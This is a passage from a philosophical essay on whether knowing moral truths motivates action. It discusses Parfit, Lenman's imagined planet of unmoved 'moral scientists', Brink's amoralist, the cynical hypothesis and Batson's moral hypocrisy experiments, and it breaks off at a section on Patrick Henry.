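Parfit accuses Mackie of the same confusion. In a 1980 book on Hume, Mackie considers moral realists who say that recognizing an act as right moves only people who already want to do whatever is right. He says these realists save morality's objectivity only by giving up its prescriptivity. Parfit takes this to mean that Mackie regards normativity as a kind of motivating force. The charge is only partly fair. The passage does suggest that view, but Mackie's later account of objective prescriptions, as reasons independent of the agent's desires, is close to Parfit's own view of what normative truths would be like.

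Parfit thinks that normative truths, if there are any, can affect what people do. He rejects the Humean view of motivation and thinks that believing one has a reason might be enough to move someone, and that a fully rational person would always act on such a belief. But he thinks it is unrealistic to hope for moral truths that could not fail to motivate us. A civilization might therefore change its ways because of normative truths it had learned, though Parfit's account leaves open how likely that is.

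The distinction protects moral realism from Hare's question, but it does not show that there are any normative truths, and Parfit says he is not trying to show this. He accepts that such truths would be very unusual, since nobody could test them by experiment or explain them by natural laws. He compares them to truths about what is necessary or possible, which we also cannot explain in empirical terms. In *On What Matters* (2011) he writes that normativity "is either an illusion, or involves irreducibly normative facts". According to Schroeder's *What Matters about Meta-ethics?*, Parfit thought that if normative truths turned out to be reducible to other kinds of truth, he and his predecessors Henry Sidgwick and W. D. Ross would have wasted much of their lives.

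### Tomasik and the book of moral truth

Brian Tomasik said that he would read a published moral truth out of interest but feel no obligation to follow it. He was replying to a kind of wager for acting as if moral realism were true. The argument is that if realism is false, nothing matters and every act has a value of zero, so only the possibility that realism is true should affect our choices.

In *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails*, Tomasik denies that the value in that case is zero. Things would still matter to us, much as most atheists still care about behaving nicely. He asks people who think they care about objective morality to imagine that it commanded them to eat live babies. He suspects they would want to get rid of such a morality, and that they feel loyal to "objective morality" only because in practice the phrase refers to ordinary human ethics.

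Jacy Reese, the same writer as Anthis, answered Tomasik with something very close to Parfit's distinction. He wrote that if moral realism is true, the moral truth is by definition what matters, whether or not Tomasik cares about it. Tomasik concedes this as a matter of definition, but he thinks the definition has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by morality, which he takes to be non-selfish considerations for action. He and Parfit may hardly disagree on the facts. Parfit would say that Tomasik could be ignoring the best reasons there are, and Tomasik could grant this and carry on as before.

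If Tomasik predicts his own behavior correctly, his remark is good evidence that some people would be unmoved, but weaker evidence that most would be. The example about babies is also extreme. If a book of moral truth told people to eat babies, they would have strong grounds to think the book was mistaken, so their refusal would show little about how they would treat a moral truth they believed. Readers might find it easier to believe that a fish's pain matters as much as their own, and Kahane's truism suggests that this belief would change what some of them ate.

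### Judging a future and forecasting it

The question of whether moral truth makes a difference can be about how good the future would be or about what will happen in it. Because of this ambiguity, Buhler changed the title of his essay, which was originally "It Doesn't Matter what the Moral Truth might be". He realized that it sounded like a claim about what matters, when he had only meant to predict what might happen.

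On Hare's view, moral realism is irrelevant both to judging a future and to forecasting it. Calling a future good expresses one's own concern about it, and forecasting it requires knowing only what its people will care about. Tomasik reaches much the same conclusion in practice. He would judge a future by what he cares about, and he would not expect a moral truth to change his own behavior.

On Parfit's view, realism can make an enormous difference to how good a future is. Suppose the fish farms run for a million years with every citizen's approval. If it is true that suffering is bad, something terrible still goes on for all that time. This is only partly good news for the optimist, because a future can then be bad even though everyone with any power over it approves. It would be no less bad if the citizens knew the truth about fish and ignored it, setting aside any value that moral knowledge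 has in itself.

The forecast depends on whether Mackie's two connections hold. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a forecaster thinks the civilization has a 40 percent chance of closing the farms out of ordinary sympathy. She then becomes convinced that moral realism is true and that the fishes' pain is objectively bad. She thinks a civilization that would otherwise keep its farms has a 50 percent chance of discovering this, and a 60 percent chance of acting on the discovery if it makes it. Her estimate that the farms will close should rise to 58 percent. If the chance of acting on the discovery is only 10 percent, her estimate should rise to 43 percent, and if the discovery moves no one, it should stay at 40. In that last case, Hare is right that objective values make no difference to what happens, even if Parfit is right that the fishes' pain is objectively bad.

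## The planet Amorality: a science of morals that nobody acts on

Some philosophers think that if a civilization minded the fishes' pain no more than before, it would not really have learned that the pain was bad, whatever its biologists had written down. The debate started with a single unmoved person, whom David Brink described in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), and later extended to a whole planet of such people.

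### One person who doesn't care

Brink's amoralist makes sincere moral judgments but has no motivation to act on them. For example, a landlady might sincerely believe that it is wrong to cheat her tenants and have no inclination at all to stop. Brink thinks such people are possible and supposes that some exist. Their possibility alone would make judgment internalism false. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, distinguishes amoralists who are logically possible, metaphysically possible, and possible under the laws of nature. Any of these would be a problem for an internalist, but the optimist only has to worry about amoralists who could really exist.

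The indifference has to be complete. Lenman (1999), in *The Externalist and the Amoralist*, describes someone who thinks it is wrong to swear. This judgment might lead her to stop swearing, or instead to raise her children not to swear or to vote for the No Swearing Party. If she curses all day but votes for the party, she is hypocritical or muddled, and she poses no problem for internalists. Lenman suggests checking any plausible story about an amoralist for leftover motives of this kind.

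In *The Language of Morals* (1952), Hare had already argued that people like the landlady use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense. When she says that cheating is wrong, she means that it is what people call "wrong", much as a guide with no religion may tell tourists that it is a sin to wear shoes in the temple. Such remarks are reports about a society, and people can make them without being motivated to act accordingly. On this reading, what the landlady says is true, but she has not made a moral judgment.

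Brink objects that this does not take the amoralist seriously. He thinks we can imagine someone who regards a demand as a real moral demand, not just a convention, "and yet remains unmoved". *The Amoralist Challenge to Internalism* (2005), a blog post that quotes Brink, argues that someone who said "Yes, that would be right, but so what?" would shock us but would still make sense. Lenman replies that this assumes the point in dispute. If the amoralist's judgment is not about other people's opinions and does not motivate her, we need an explanation of what it is about before we can know what we are supposed to imagine.

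An amoralist might also disagree with everyone around her about what is wrong, which seems to show that she is not reporting their opinions. Lenman points out that an atheist can think he interprets scripture better than believers do, and can be right. But this is only possible when the disagreement is small. We would understand a man who announced, as his own religion, that the gods are a gang of malevolent tadpoles, but not if he offered this as an interpretation of St. Paul. Similarly, if the landlady said that the only wrong act was whistling on Tuesdays, and that she didn't care about it, we would wonder what she meant by "wrong".

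The landlady's ability to sort right acts from wrong ones may not prove that she understands the words, either. Bromwich, in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, borrows an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge. Albert can pick out sofas as reliably as anyone, but he has come to believe that they are works of art or religious objects, and that most would collapse if people sat on them. He applies the word correctly but does not understand what a sofa is. An internalist can say something similar about the amoralist, though the comparison is not exact, because Albert has a strange theory about sofas and the amoralist need not have one about morality. Bromwich accepts this and claims only that correct use is not enough to show understanding, so the amoralist does not put the burden of proof on internalists.

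Ordinary opinion seems to favor Brink. In a study reported in 2004, Shaun Nichols described a psychopath who says that hurting people is wrong but doesn't care and hurts them anyway. Most of his subjects thought the psychopath really did understand that it was wrong. That is decent evidence about how people use the word "understand". But Nichols's psychopath could have learned which acts to call wrong from people who do care, and a civilization where nobody cared would have no such people to learn from.

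### Moral scientists

Lenman asks readers to suppose that externalism is true and to imagine a planet called Amorality. Its people are much better than we are at finding out what is right and wrong. They are curious about it but don't otherwise care. Their universities have morality departments, where "moral scientists" work full time to detect the moral facts. Their discoveries go into the scientific record but have no effect on what anybody wants or does. The work is like the more refined branches of astrophysics or pure mathematics, interesting to those who like that sort of thing.

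The inhabitants need not be wicked. In a footnote, he allows that they might behave like upstanding citizens, as long as they have some other motive. The planet is strange only because their moral knowledge never affects how they act.

Lenman calls the story preposterous. If externalism were true, he argues, it should not be, because a planet of amoralists would just be a large number of people like Brink's. An internalist can explain why it is preposterous by extending Hare's point:

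1. When an amoralist calls something good, she means that other people think it good.
2. Suppose that everyone on a planet is an amoralist.
3. Then the other people, when they think something good, are also thinking only that others think it good.
4. Those others are thinking the same about still others, and so on without end.
5. So nobody on the planet ever has a thought about the thing itself, and the word "good" has no meaning there.

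He compares this to a newspaper competition in which entrants must rank photographs of women in the order that the other entrants will choose. People can play because they already know what beauty is and can guess at one another's tastes. If nobody had ever called anyone beautiful except in this competition, the entrants would not know where to begin. In the same way, the inverted-commas use of "good" depends on an ordinary use of the word, which Amorality lacks; there, "the parasite has no host".

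The regress is sound, but it refutes the view that amoralists are only reporting what others think, which Brink never accepted. So Lenman also has to show that the moral scientists could not mean anything else by "good", and he goes through the alternatives. Suppose good things are in fact those that help creatures flourish. An externalist might say that "good" simply *means* this. The planet would then be possible, and its morality departments would be doing something like veterinary science. Lenman concedes that this is consistent but thinks it changes the subject, since nobody could then explain why people have always looked to the word "good" when deciding what to do.

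More plausibly, the externalist might say that goodness turned out to be what helps creatures flourish, as water turned out to be H2O. Lenman then asks what people meant by "good" before they found this out. The answer cannot refer to flourishing, and an externalist cannot appeal to motives either. He thinks nobody has ever given such an answer. His last alternative is that goodness is a property of its own kind that cannot be explained in other terms. If that is all we can learn about the moral facts, he says, perhaps the alien scientists are right not to care. Derek Parfit, who also thought that normative truths could not be explained in other terms, would have denied that this made them unimportant.

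Many realists can defend the comparison with water. Tenenbaum, in *Externalism, motivation, and moral knowledge*, describes an influential kind of ethical naturalist who thinks that we can know about moral properties the way we know about physical or chemical ones, and that moral terms help to explain what we observe. On such a view, moral scientists are no odder than chemists. People could talk about water for thousands of years without knowing its composition because they were in contact with it and their use of the word depended on it. Perhaps "good" works the same way.

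On Earth, the word "good" presumably refers to what it does because people have a long history of praising, blaming and trying to make things better. Nobody on Amorality has ever done any of this out of moral concern. A naturalist can easily explain how one landlady came to have moral beliefs that don't move her, because her neighbors taught her the words. It is harder to explain how moral beliefs arose on a planet where nobody has ever been moved by them. If there is an answer, it must be that moral facts help to explain other things that interest the inhabitants, such as why some of their cities are full of riots and others are not.

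### Studying what is delicious without eating

Even if the moral scientists do not have our concept of goodness, they might be studying goodness under another name. Lenman answers this suggestion with a comparison. Suppose that the inhabitants of Amorality do not eat and have never heard of animals that do. Out of pure curiosity, other scientists there are investigating a property they call G, which belongs to exactly the substances that we find delicious. If their papers reached Earth, our chefs would be thrilled.

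He thinks it would still be wrong to say that these scientists have been investigating deliciousness, or making judgments about food that somehow fail to move them, because they have no concept of deliciousness. We can connect G with deliciousness only because we have tasted things. However much the scientists learn about G, they cannot know, as we do, that G things are yummy. He thinks the same is true of the moral scientists and goodness.

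The comparison with taste, like the one between values and colors, does not suit moral realists, because what is delicious plausibly depends on how eaters respond to it. Realists would prefer to compare the moral scientists to beings who never eat but discover that arsenic is poisonous to humans. Those beings would know this about arsenic even if they felt no urge to warn us. Someone not already inclined to think that goodness depends on our responses has little reason to accept the comparison with taste.

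### Brink's appeal to human nature

Brink has a different explanation of why the planet seems absurd. He denies only that the connection between moral judgment and motivation is part of the *concept* of a moral judgment. It may instead come from what morality requires and from deep facts about human beings. If Hume was right that sympathy is deeply rooted in nearly everyone, then nearly everyone will have some desire to do what morality asks on behalf of others. Moral motivation can then be "widespread and predictable" without being necessary, universal or strong enough to override everything else.

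Lenman develops this reply further on Brink's behalf. Perhaps what is good for human beings is so bound up with human nature that we can hardly conceive of humans who know what it is and do not want it. If so, to picture Amorality we have to picture either minds utterly unlike ours or moral facts utterly unlike the real ones, and it is no surprise that the result seems strange.

But Lenman thinks this reply undermines Brink's original argument. If human nature makes a planet of amoralists absurd, it should make a single amoralist just as absurd, and Brink's argument against internalism requires a single amoralist to be possible.

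Brink can answer this difficulty, because a trait can be nearly universal without being universal. It is easy to imagine meeting one of the few people born unable to feel pain, but much harder to imagine a whole planet of them, since most would die of untreated injuries before they could have children. Someone without sympathy can likewise get by among people who have it, but a society in which nobody had any might not manage to raise its young. This explains why the planet is harder to believe in than the landlady. It does not explain why the moral scientists' work should seem *meaningless*, if it does, but readers may not be good at telling the meaningless from the merely outlandish.

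On another version of the reply, believing that something helps creatures flourish always motivates people, and only believing that it is *good* may fail to. Lenman makes fun of the resulting amoralist. She works as hard for others' flourishing as any saint, because she thinks it terribly important, but she uses the word "good" for something else, which she doesn't care about. He says this is less a moral failing than a mistake about vocabulary. An optimist would welcome a civilization of such people.

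Brink's explanation gives the optimist some comfort, since our descendants may well inherit our sympathies. But on this explanation the good conduct comes from sympathy, and sympathetic people might treat one another well without knowing any moral theory.

### A planet that stopped caring

Joshua Gert and Alfred Mele answered Lenman in 2005 with *An Interplanetary Exploration*. They describe a planet called Alpha, whose inhabitants have a strong genetic disposition to acquire a general desire to do whatever they morally ought to do. Then a catastrophe leaves all of them deeply listless. They still judge that they ought to do certain things, but these judgments no longer motivate anyone. Gert and Mele think this is possible. If it is, every member of a community can be an amoralist at the same time.

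Alpha avoids the regress because its people learned what "right" and "wrong" mean while they still cared. They kept this knowledge after the catastrophe, just as a chef who loses her sense of taste still knows what "salty" means.

Lenman discussed individual cases of this kind of listlessness, which philosophers call accidie. He asks whether the sufferer at least wants to want to do what she thinks she ought. If so, she has the kind of desire his internalism requires, since he counts second-order desires. If not, she is another amoralist, a case he thinks he has already dealt with. The people of Alpha may well wish that they still cared, in which case he can accept the story. If they don't even wish this, he has to say that a whole planet lost its moral beliefs without changing its mind about anything, which is hard to believe.

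Alpha is also a more plausible picture than Amorality of a civilization unmoved by its moral knowledge, because it has a history. We can imagine a people who worked out their ethics during a struggle against slavery, taught it in school for a thousand years, and gradually stopped feeling anything about it. The longer this lasted, the more we might doubt that the schoolchildren understood what they were reciting, but the knowledge would not disappear in any particular year.

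### Communal internalism

Many philosophers accept communal internalism, the view that one person can be an amoralist but a whole community cannot. Philippa Foot wrote in 1978 that moral terms are by their meaning "in general used for teaching particular kinds of conduct", though this implies nothing about how any particular speaker must feel. Simon Blackburn similarly grants externalists that individual amoralists are possible, but thinks they can exist only against a background in which talk of duty does express concern.

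James Dreier's *Internalism and speaker relativism* (1990) describes a community of Sadists, an example that Tresan retells in *Metaethical Internalism* (2008). The community is much like ours, except that its attitudes are reversed. The Sadists have a word they apply to the acts we call right, such as helping people and keeping promises, and these acts repel them. Most of us would hesitate to translate their word as "right". Dreier uses the link between moral judgment and motive to argue for a kind of moral relativism. That would not help the optimist, who starts from moral realism.

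Tresan's explanation of communal internalism makes it much less threatening to realists. It is necessarily true that parents have children, but this is a fact about the word "parent". Your mother could have had no children and still been the same woman. In the same way, we may call a belief "moral" only if people generally use beliefs like it to guide action. Similarly, there would be no money in a world where nobody bought or sold anything, but a bill that a shopkeeper frames and never spends is still money. An amoralist's moral belief is like the framed bill. Tresan took up the communal view separately in *The Challenge of Communal Internalism* (2009).

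If this is right, the scientists on Amorality may believe exactly what we believe about the fish, and for them it can be true for the same reasons. Their belief doesn't count as a *moral* belief, because nobody there acts on such beliefs. The disagreement about the planet then looks much smaller, since both sides can accept the same description of the scientists and their records.

Philosophers have also challenged communal internalism with the cynical hypothesis, the possibility that everyone does the right thing only for the sake of their reputation.

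The assumption that moral judgments are all alike may also be mistaken. Sackris (2021), in *Famine, Affluence, and Amorality*, sees little reason to think that first-person moral judgments share any essential motivational features. A civilization could then be moved by some of its moral knowledge and ignore the rest. Its members might be scrupulous about debts and promises to one another but read the reports about the fish with only mild interest. That seems more likely than a planet of saints or of moral scientists, and it resembles the way many people live now.

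### Whether this only moves the gap

If Lenman is right, nobody who knows the moral truth is indifferent to it. As with judgment internalism in general, it is then doubtful whether civilizations will ever know the moral truth, since better instruments and more researchers would not be enough to discover it. If Brink is right, the planet is possible, and any sufficiently clever civilization can know the moral truth and ignore it.

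Suppose that eighty of a hundred advanced civilizations work out that the fishes' pain is bad, or at least write down the sentence and have excellent evidence for it. Thirty of the eighty are moved and close their fish farms. On Brink's view, all eighty know the moral truth and fifty ignore it, while on Lenman's view, only the thirty that act on it know it. The fish are equally well off on both views, because the same thirty civilizations close their farms.

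Peter Singer made the general point in 1973 in *The Triviality Of The Debate Over "Is-Ought" And The Definition Of "Moral"*, which compares two opposite ways of defining morality. Under what he calls neutralism, a person's moral principles are the ones she treats as overriding, whatever their content. Under descriptivism, a principle counts as moral only if it has a certain content, such as an impartial concern with suffering and happiness.

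He tests them with the case of Jack, who wants Bill to give money to famine relief instead of buying a Mercedes. If neutralism is correct and Jack can show that Bill's own moral principles require the gift, Bill will give the money, so long as he acts rationally. But Bill can say that his moral principles count only his own suffering and that of his family and friends, and Jack cannot fault him. If descriptivism is correct, Jack can prove from the facts that Bill morally ought to give. But Bill can reply that he isn't interested in morality. Either way, the facts about the famine alone do not move Bill to give. To move him, Jack would have to appeal to his sympathy, or to the fulfillment people find in helping others, and he could make the same appeal under either definition.

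Singer also considers a compromise, which Hare defended. On this view, moral principles must guide the person who holds them, and she must be willing to apply them to everyone. That lets Jack ask how Bill would feel if he were the one starving. It still leaves out the egoist, who has no such principles and doesn't want any. Singer concludes that no definition of morality can close the gap between facts and action, and that a definition can only place the word "moral" on one side of it or the other.

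This is right about the hundred civilizations, and it exposes a weakness in the argument for optimism. Singer warns against defining morality by suffering and happiness, so that people can discover moral truths by studying the facts, and then switching to a definition on which people must act on their moral principles because those principles are overriding. An optimist who says that advanced civilizations will discover the moral truth probably means something that clever people can find out by research. When she adds that those who know it will act on it, she may mean something that nobody can know without caring about it. Each premise can be plausible separately, but the conclusion does not follow unless knowing the moral truth means the same thing in both.

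The dispute may still be about more than words. If Lenman's comparison with taste holds, people who care about the fish know something that the moral scientists don't, and definitions can't settle whether that is so. Singer's argument applies to the more ordinary moral facts that most realists defend, but not to values of Plato's kind, which would motivate anyone who knew them.

### When the records reach people who care

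Suppose people on Earth read the findings of Amorality's morality departments and thought them more important than anything else they had ever read. Lenman, who credits this suggestion to Vernon Pratt, asks whether we could then conclude that the scientists had been studying goodness all along. He thinks we could, but only because of how *we* respond to the findings.

That may be the correct answer to a question about concepts, but it matters much less to anyone who could benefit from the records. A poor and kindly people on a nearby planet might boil a certain shellfish alive because they don't know that it feels anything. They get hold of the archive, look up the shellfish, and change the way they cook. It makes no difference to the shellfish whether the archive contains moral knowledge or only a list that kind people can use. Ronald Milo, who also defended the possibility of amoralists,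 speculated that people might go to one for advice, as a recognized expert on moral questions she didn't care about herself.

The readers would have to decide how far to trust the archive. The chefs could taste the G substances, but there is no equally simple test for goodness. If the readers read that the shellfish suffers, they could check the physiological evidence in the archive. If they read that they had a duty to abandon their parents, they would have to examine the argument, and they might reasonably decide that the moral scientists had been measuring something else. On Brink's view, they could treat the scientists like other experts with a good record in a difficult subject. On Lenman's, they would first have to find out whether they had reason to care about the property in the records. So the archive would probably do the most good for readers who already had the right concerns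 but lacked the facts.

The best case for thinking that an unmoved civilization is better than an ignorant one is that it leaves behind moral research that later readers could use. Those readers could even be its own descendants. If a later generation on Amorality began to care about others, it would find the research already done, while a similar generation on an ignorant planet would have to start from the beginning and might do a lot of harm on the way.

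But the archive is useful only if such readers exist and have the power to act. If the moral scientists' government had already taken over every neighboring planet, the people best placed to use the archive might be its subjects, who would be unable to change practices such as how shellfish are cooked. The unmoved civilization would also have to maintain the archive and let outsiders see it, and people who regard ethics as a theoretical science like astrophysics could easily cut the funding.

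## A society that does right only to look good

The moral scientists of Amorality never act on their moral knowledge. Another kind of unmoved civilization might follow its moral knowledge quite closely, because its members want a good reputation. In *Internalists Beware*, Björnsson and Francén Olinder ask readers to suppose that we are such a civilization. On what they call the cynical hypothesis, people hold sincere moral opinions, but neither those opinions nor any desire to be moral ever moves them. People do what they think is right only because they expect to gain by it, and what they gain is often the appearance of being moral, to others and to themselves.

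### Adjusting the picture and adjusting the action

The idea resembles one in Plato's *Republic*, where Glaucon tells of a shepherd whose ring makes him invisible. The shepherd uses it to seduce a queen and seize the throne, and Glaucon argues that anyone with such a ring would behave as badly.

Björnsson and Francén Olinder add an evolutionary hypothesis. Early humans who thought in terms of right and wrong could track which acts helped or damaged cooperation. They also came to dislike and punish other people's wrongdoing, which gave everyone a good reason to avoid looking like a wrongdoer. But on this hypothesis, nobody evolved a direct desire to act rightly. People appear moral more convincingly when they believe they are, so they also evolved a strong tendency to think that their own motives were moral.

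Suppose a dentist wants to deduct her holiday from her taxes as a business expense, although she thinks this kind of cheating is wrong. She can go on condemning tax cheats while pretending she isn't one, perhaps by having lunch with another dentist at the resort and calling it a conference. Or she can persuade herself that the deduction isn't wrong, because the government would only waste the money. Björnsson and Francén Olinder illustrate the second method with slavery in the American South, whose defenders called forced labor a fair return for the masters' protection.

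If neither method works, perhaps because her accountant questions the hotel bill, the dentist may change her action instead and pay the tax. She then does what she thinks is right, but only because looking dishonest would be worse for her than paying the tax.

People who risk their lives for strangers are an obvious difficulty. Björnsson and Francén Olinder suggest that some of these heroes have an unusually strong sense of being watched, perhaps by God, while others underestimate the danger or enjoy it. Others may have joined a cause because it gave their lives meaning, and the cause happened to be moral. Any of these explanations could be true of a particular hero, but with so many available, the hypothesis could fit almost any behavior, which makes it hard to test.

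### The coin and the mirror

Björnsson and Francén Olinder cite experiments by the psychologist Daniel Batson. *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson 1997) describes three small studies of 80 female undergraduates. Each participant assigned one task to herself and another to a second participant, who did not really exist. One task offered raffle tickets for a cash prize, and the other was dull and offered nothing. She decided alone, and the experimenters told her that the other participant would never know who had chosen. In the first study, 16 of 20 gave themselves the better task.

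In another version, the experimenters mentioned that most people thought it fairest to give both participants an equal chance, and they supplied a coin. Ten of 20 participants said they had flipped it. Nine of those ten gave themselves the better task, and so did nine of the ten who didn't flip. A fair coin would give the better task to at least nine of ten people only about 1 percent of the time, so some of them almost certainly ignored the result. Yet those who flipped rated the morality of how they had assigned the tasks at 7.30 on a nine-point scale, against 4.00 for those who hadn't.

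These participants seem to have adjusted the picture, and further versions of the experiment help to show how. In *Moral Hypocrisy*, Batson and colleagues (1999) labeled the sides of the coin so that the winner was clear, but the results still favored the person tossing it. When they put a mirror in front of the participants, the share who gave themselves the better task fell to 50 percent among those who flipped the coin, as expected from a fair coin, and to about 60 percent among those who didn't. The mirror had this effect only when the experimenters had brought up fairness beforehand. Otherwise, participants tended to change their standards to suit their behavior, and four of them said that the most moral choice was to take the better task themselves.

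*Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (Sie 2015) describes one version of an experiment in which participants knew the other person would learn how they had assigned the tasks. Eighty percent then used the coin, but they took the better task as often as before. When the experimenters added the threat of electric shocks for poor performance, only 30 percent used the coin, and everyone took the better task.

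Sie doubts that these results show that people care only about looking moral. The groups were often small, and it isn't clear that taking the better task was wrong. Sie argues that if you notice an expensive bracelet while helping a stranger pick up her groceries, you don't have to share your luck with someone who arrives a moment later. The participants may have felt much the same about getting to choose, until the experimenters suggested otherwise. This is a reasonable defense of people who openly took the better task, but not of those who pretended to let a coin decide. Sie thinks even their pretense shows how much people care about morality, since otherwise they wouldn't bother to deceive themselves.

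### Whether later studies agree

Later researchers have found the coin effect again, though usually in a weaker form. Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange (2019), in *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, ran three online studies with 1,151 people, who divided a 5-minute and a 20-minute arithmetic task between themselves and a partner. In two of the studies, participants could toss a coin of their own. Of the 343 who said they did, 69 percent took the shorter task. If the coins were fair, about half of these people lost the toss, and nearly four in ten of the losers took the shorter task anyway, compared with eight in ten by the same calculation for Batson's ten coin-flippers. In the third study, which used a computerized randomizer, 88 percent took the shorter task, close to the 90 percent among Batson's coin-flippers.

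The larger samples make the coin effect fairly convincing, but they also suggest that most people who lost a private toss of their own coin accepted the result. A defender of the cynical hypothesis can say that these people wanted to look good to themselves. The mirror result, which seemed to support this idea, has held up less well than the coin result. In *The Influence of Self and Social Image Concerns on Lying*, Bašić and Quercia (2020) asked people to roll a die in private and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. Honest reports would average 3.5. People who watched a video of a newsreader while reporting averaged 4.70, and those who watched live video of their own face averaged 4.62, not a significant difference. Those who could see another participant watching them averaged 4.34, although the observer saw only the report, not the die.

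Other evidence on mirrors is mixed. *My Voice Capturing My Attention to Myself* found that a mirror had no effect on cheating among Japanese participants. *Online Academic Cheating in Young Children and its Prevention* found that children cheated less when they could see themselves live on screen. Both studies used different tasks from Batson's, so they don't refute his result, but they give little reason to expect a mirror to make adults honest.

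On the cynical hypothesis, people also believe their own performance. *Moral hypocrisy* (2014), a later paper with the same main title as Batson's, describes three studies with 256 participants in all. In the third, people would let a supposedly fair coin decide payoffs only if they could fudge the result. That looks more like deliberately deceiving others than deceiving oneself.

The best evidence against the hypothesis is how often people are honest when lying would pay. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined data from 90 experiments and found that people lie surprisingly little. They then ran new experiments to compare explanations, and concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. So the hypothesis seems to be right that wanting to look good is a common motive, but wrong to leave out the desire to be honest.

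### Why a false hypothesis can still refute internalism

Björnsson and Francén Olinder also think the cynical hypothesis is probably false. They see no reason to believe it, and they expect that evolution would soon have given hypocrites at least some real moral motivation. Presumably a person who has to work out every time whether anyone is watching will sometimes get it wrong, and with a modest conscience she wouldn't need to work it out.

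But their argument requires only that the hypothesis *could* be true of us. Suppose psychologists established that nobody has ever kept a promise except to look good. We would probably still say that people think it is wrong to break promises, and conclude that we had been mistaken about why they keep them. If so, the concept of a moral opinion allows a whole community to hold moral opinions without moral motives. That contradicts communal internalism, which allows for individual amoralists but not for a community of them. It is compatible with the weaker view that moral opinions must come with some motive, which might be a selfish one.

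An internalist could reply that if the psychologists were right, we would have discovered that there are no moral opinions. When people stopped believing in magical powers, they concluded that there were no witches, not that witches were ordinary women. Björnsson and Francén Olinder answer that the whole point of calling someone a witch was to say she had magical powers, whereas we have many reasons to keep track of moral opinions whatever lies behind them. A landlord wants to know whether his tenants think withholding rent is wrong, and he would still want to know if he learned that they pay only to look good.

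This also helps explain why Amorality seems so strange. Björnsson and Francén Olinder borrow an example from Saul Kripke. If explorers found reptiles in a distant jungle that looked just like tigers, we would say that they weren't tigers. But if all the animals we have ever called tigers turned out to be reptiles, we would say that tigers are reptiles. When philosophers imagine a faraway planet of amoralists, they compare its people with us, assume that our own moral opinions motivate us, and conclude that the aliens' opinions aren't moral opinions. That conclusion depends on a belief about human psychology that could be false.

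The argument is convincing against anyone who thinks that the meaning of the words settles whether moral opinions must motivate us. But it leaves open a view that Björnsson and Francén Olinder call metaphysical internalism. Perhaps research will show that our moral opinions motivate us by their nature. We might then refuse to call anything else a moral opinion, just as we refuse to call a liquid water unless it is H2O.

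Some people may not share their intuitions, either. Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues tried to replicate Shaun Nichols's study, in which most people said that an indifferent psychopath understood that hurting others was wrong, and got quite different results. Their own surveys suggest that people are more willing to say that someone who lacks moral motivation has moral understanding than that they have moral beliefs, and that most people have an internalist conception of moral belief. This weakens the support that Nichols's study gave to Brink. But the surveys were about individuals who lack moral motivation, so they don't show what people would say if we all turned out to lack it.

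### Ridge's reply

The philosopher Michael Ridge defends internalism against the cynical hypothesis by concentrating on judgments about blame:

1. If someone judges that she would deserve blame for not doing something, she is committed to thinking that she has decisive reason to do it.
2. If she has decisive reason to do it, then she must do it, all things considered.
3. Anyone who judges that she must do something, all things considered, is motivated to do it, unless she is irrational.
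4. So anyone who judges that she would deserve blame for not doing something, and keeps that judgment while deciding what to do, is motivated to do it, unless she is irrational.

Ridge takes the first step from Stephen Darwall, who argues that we can fairly blame people only if they were able to see decisive reason to act otherwise. It would be odd to tell someone that he had acted perfectly reasonably but deserved to be resented for it.

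The motive in step 4 could still be selfish, so Ridge adds that a person is less than fully rational if she sees that the moral reasons for an act are decisive but does it only for a reason she considers trivial. He allows an exception when she acts on another reason that is also decisive. For example, the dentist may think that honesty requires her to pay the tax and that she will go to prison if she doesn't. If each reason is decisive by itself, she can rationally pay out of fear. Ridge concludes that if nobody is ever moved by judgments of blame except through self-interest, then either everyone is irrational or, by a strange coincidence, everyone has a decisive selfish reason whenever they have a decisive moral one.

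Brink would probably reject the first step, because he thinks a moral requirement need not give everyone a reason to follow it. But even if Ridge is right, he has not shown that the society in the cynical hypothesis couldn't exist. Its members might be irrational, often ignoring reasons they recognize as decisive. An optimist who relied on Ridge's argument would have to show that advanced civilizations won't be irrational in this way.

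### Two valleys

A society of this kind can still be much better than an ignorant one. Suppose the farmers in two valleys all care about themselves, their children and their reputations. In the first, everyone knows that it is wrong to cheat workers or make animals suffer. In the second, nobody knows either, and people admire whoever gives the grandest harvest feast.

A farmer can save $1,000 a year by cheating the people who pick his fruit, and another $1,000 by crowding his pigs into a dark shed. In the first valley, getting caught at either would cost him $5,000 in lost trade. The pickers talk to people in the village, so if he cheats them there is a 50 percent chance that everyone will find out. The expected cost is $2,500, more than he would save, so he pays them in full. The pigs can't tell anyone and the shed has no windows, so the chance of getting caught is only 5 percent. The expected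 cost is $250, so he crowds them in.

In the second valley, the farmer cheats his pickers and spends the money on his feast. Both farmers want to be admired, but the first farmer's neighbors know what to admire because they have moral knowledge. His pickers are better off as a result, even though neither farmer cares about them.

The pigs are no better off in the first valley, and neither are the people downstream when the farmer empties a drum of pesticide into the river at night. The people can complain, but they don't know who did it. The farmer may even join the search for the culprit, because people would notice if he didn't.

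The first valley might be worse for the pigs, because its farmer has a reason to lock the shed. In the second valley the shed is open, and a soft-hearted neighbor might look in and bring some straw. But if a rival photographed the shed, the first farmer would have to clean it up, while the second would see no reason to. So moral knowledge can protect even victims who can't complain, provided that someone else sees what is happening and has something to gain by objecting.

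That protection fails if everyone in the valley buys the farmer's cheap bacon. The neighbors then have as much reason as he does to distort the facts. They can all agree that pigs like the dark, and the pigs can't contradict them. Even victims who can speak may be ignored if the people whose good opinion matters are also profiting, as the history of slavery shows.

This is also a reason to doubt that the valley would go on knowing the truth about pigs. If people hold moral opinions partly to excuse themselves, they will tend to lose the inconvenient ones, especially when no one they need to impress would object. A civilization like this might keep accurate views about the ethics of contracts for as long as its members traded with one another, but gradually accept so many excuses for the sheds that after a few centuries it no longer knew they were wrong.

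## Patrick Henry and Huckleberry Finn: knowing without acting, acting without knowing

The farmers in the first valley would need centuries of excuses to forget that their sheds were wrong. Patrick Henry, the Virginia politician famous for demanding liberty or death, knew that slavery was wrong and in 1773 refused to make excuses for it, but he still owned slaves. Huck, who narrates Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), instead helps a man escape from slavery while feeling sure that he is doing wrong.

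### Henry's letter

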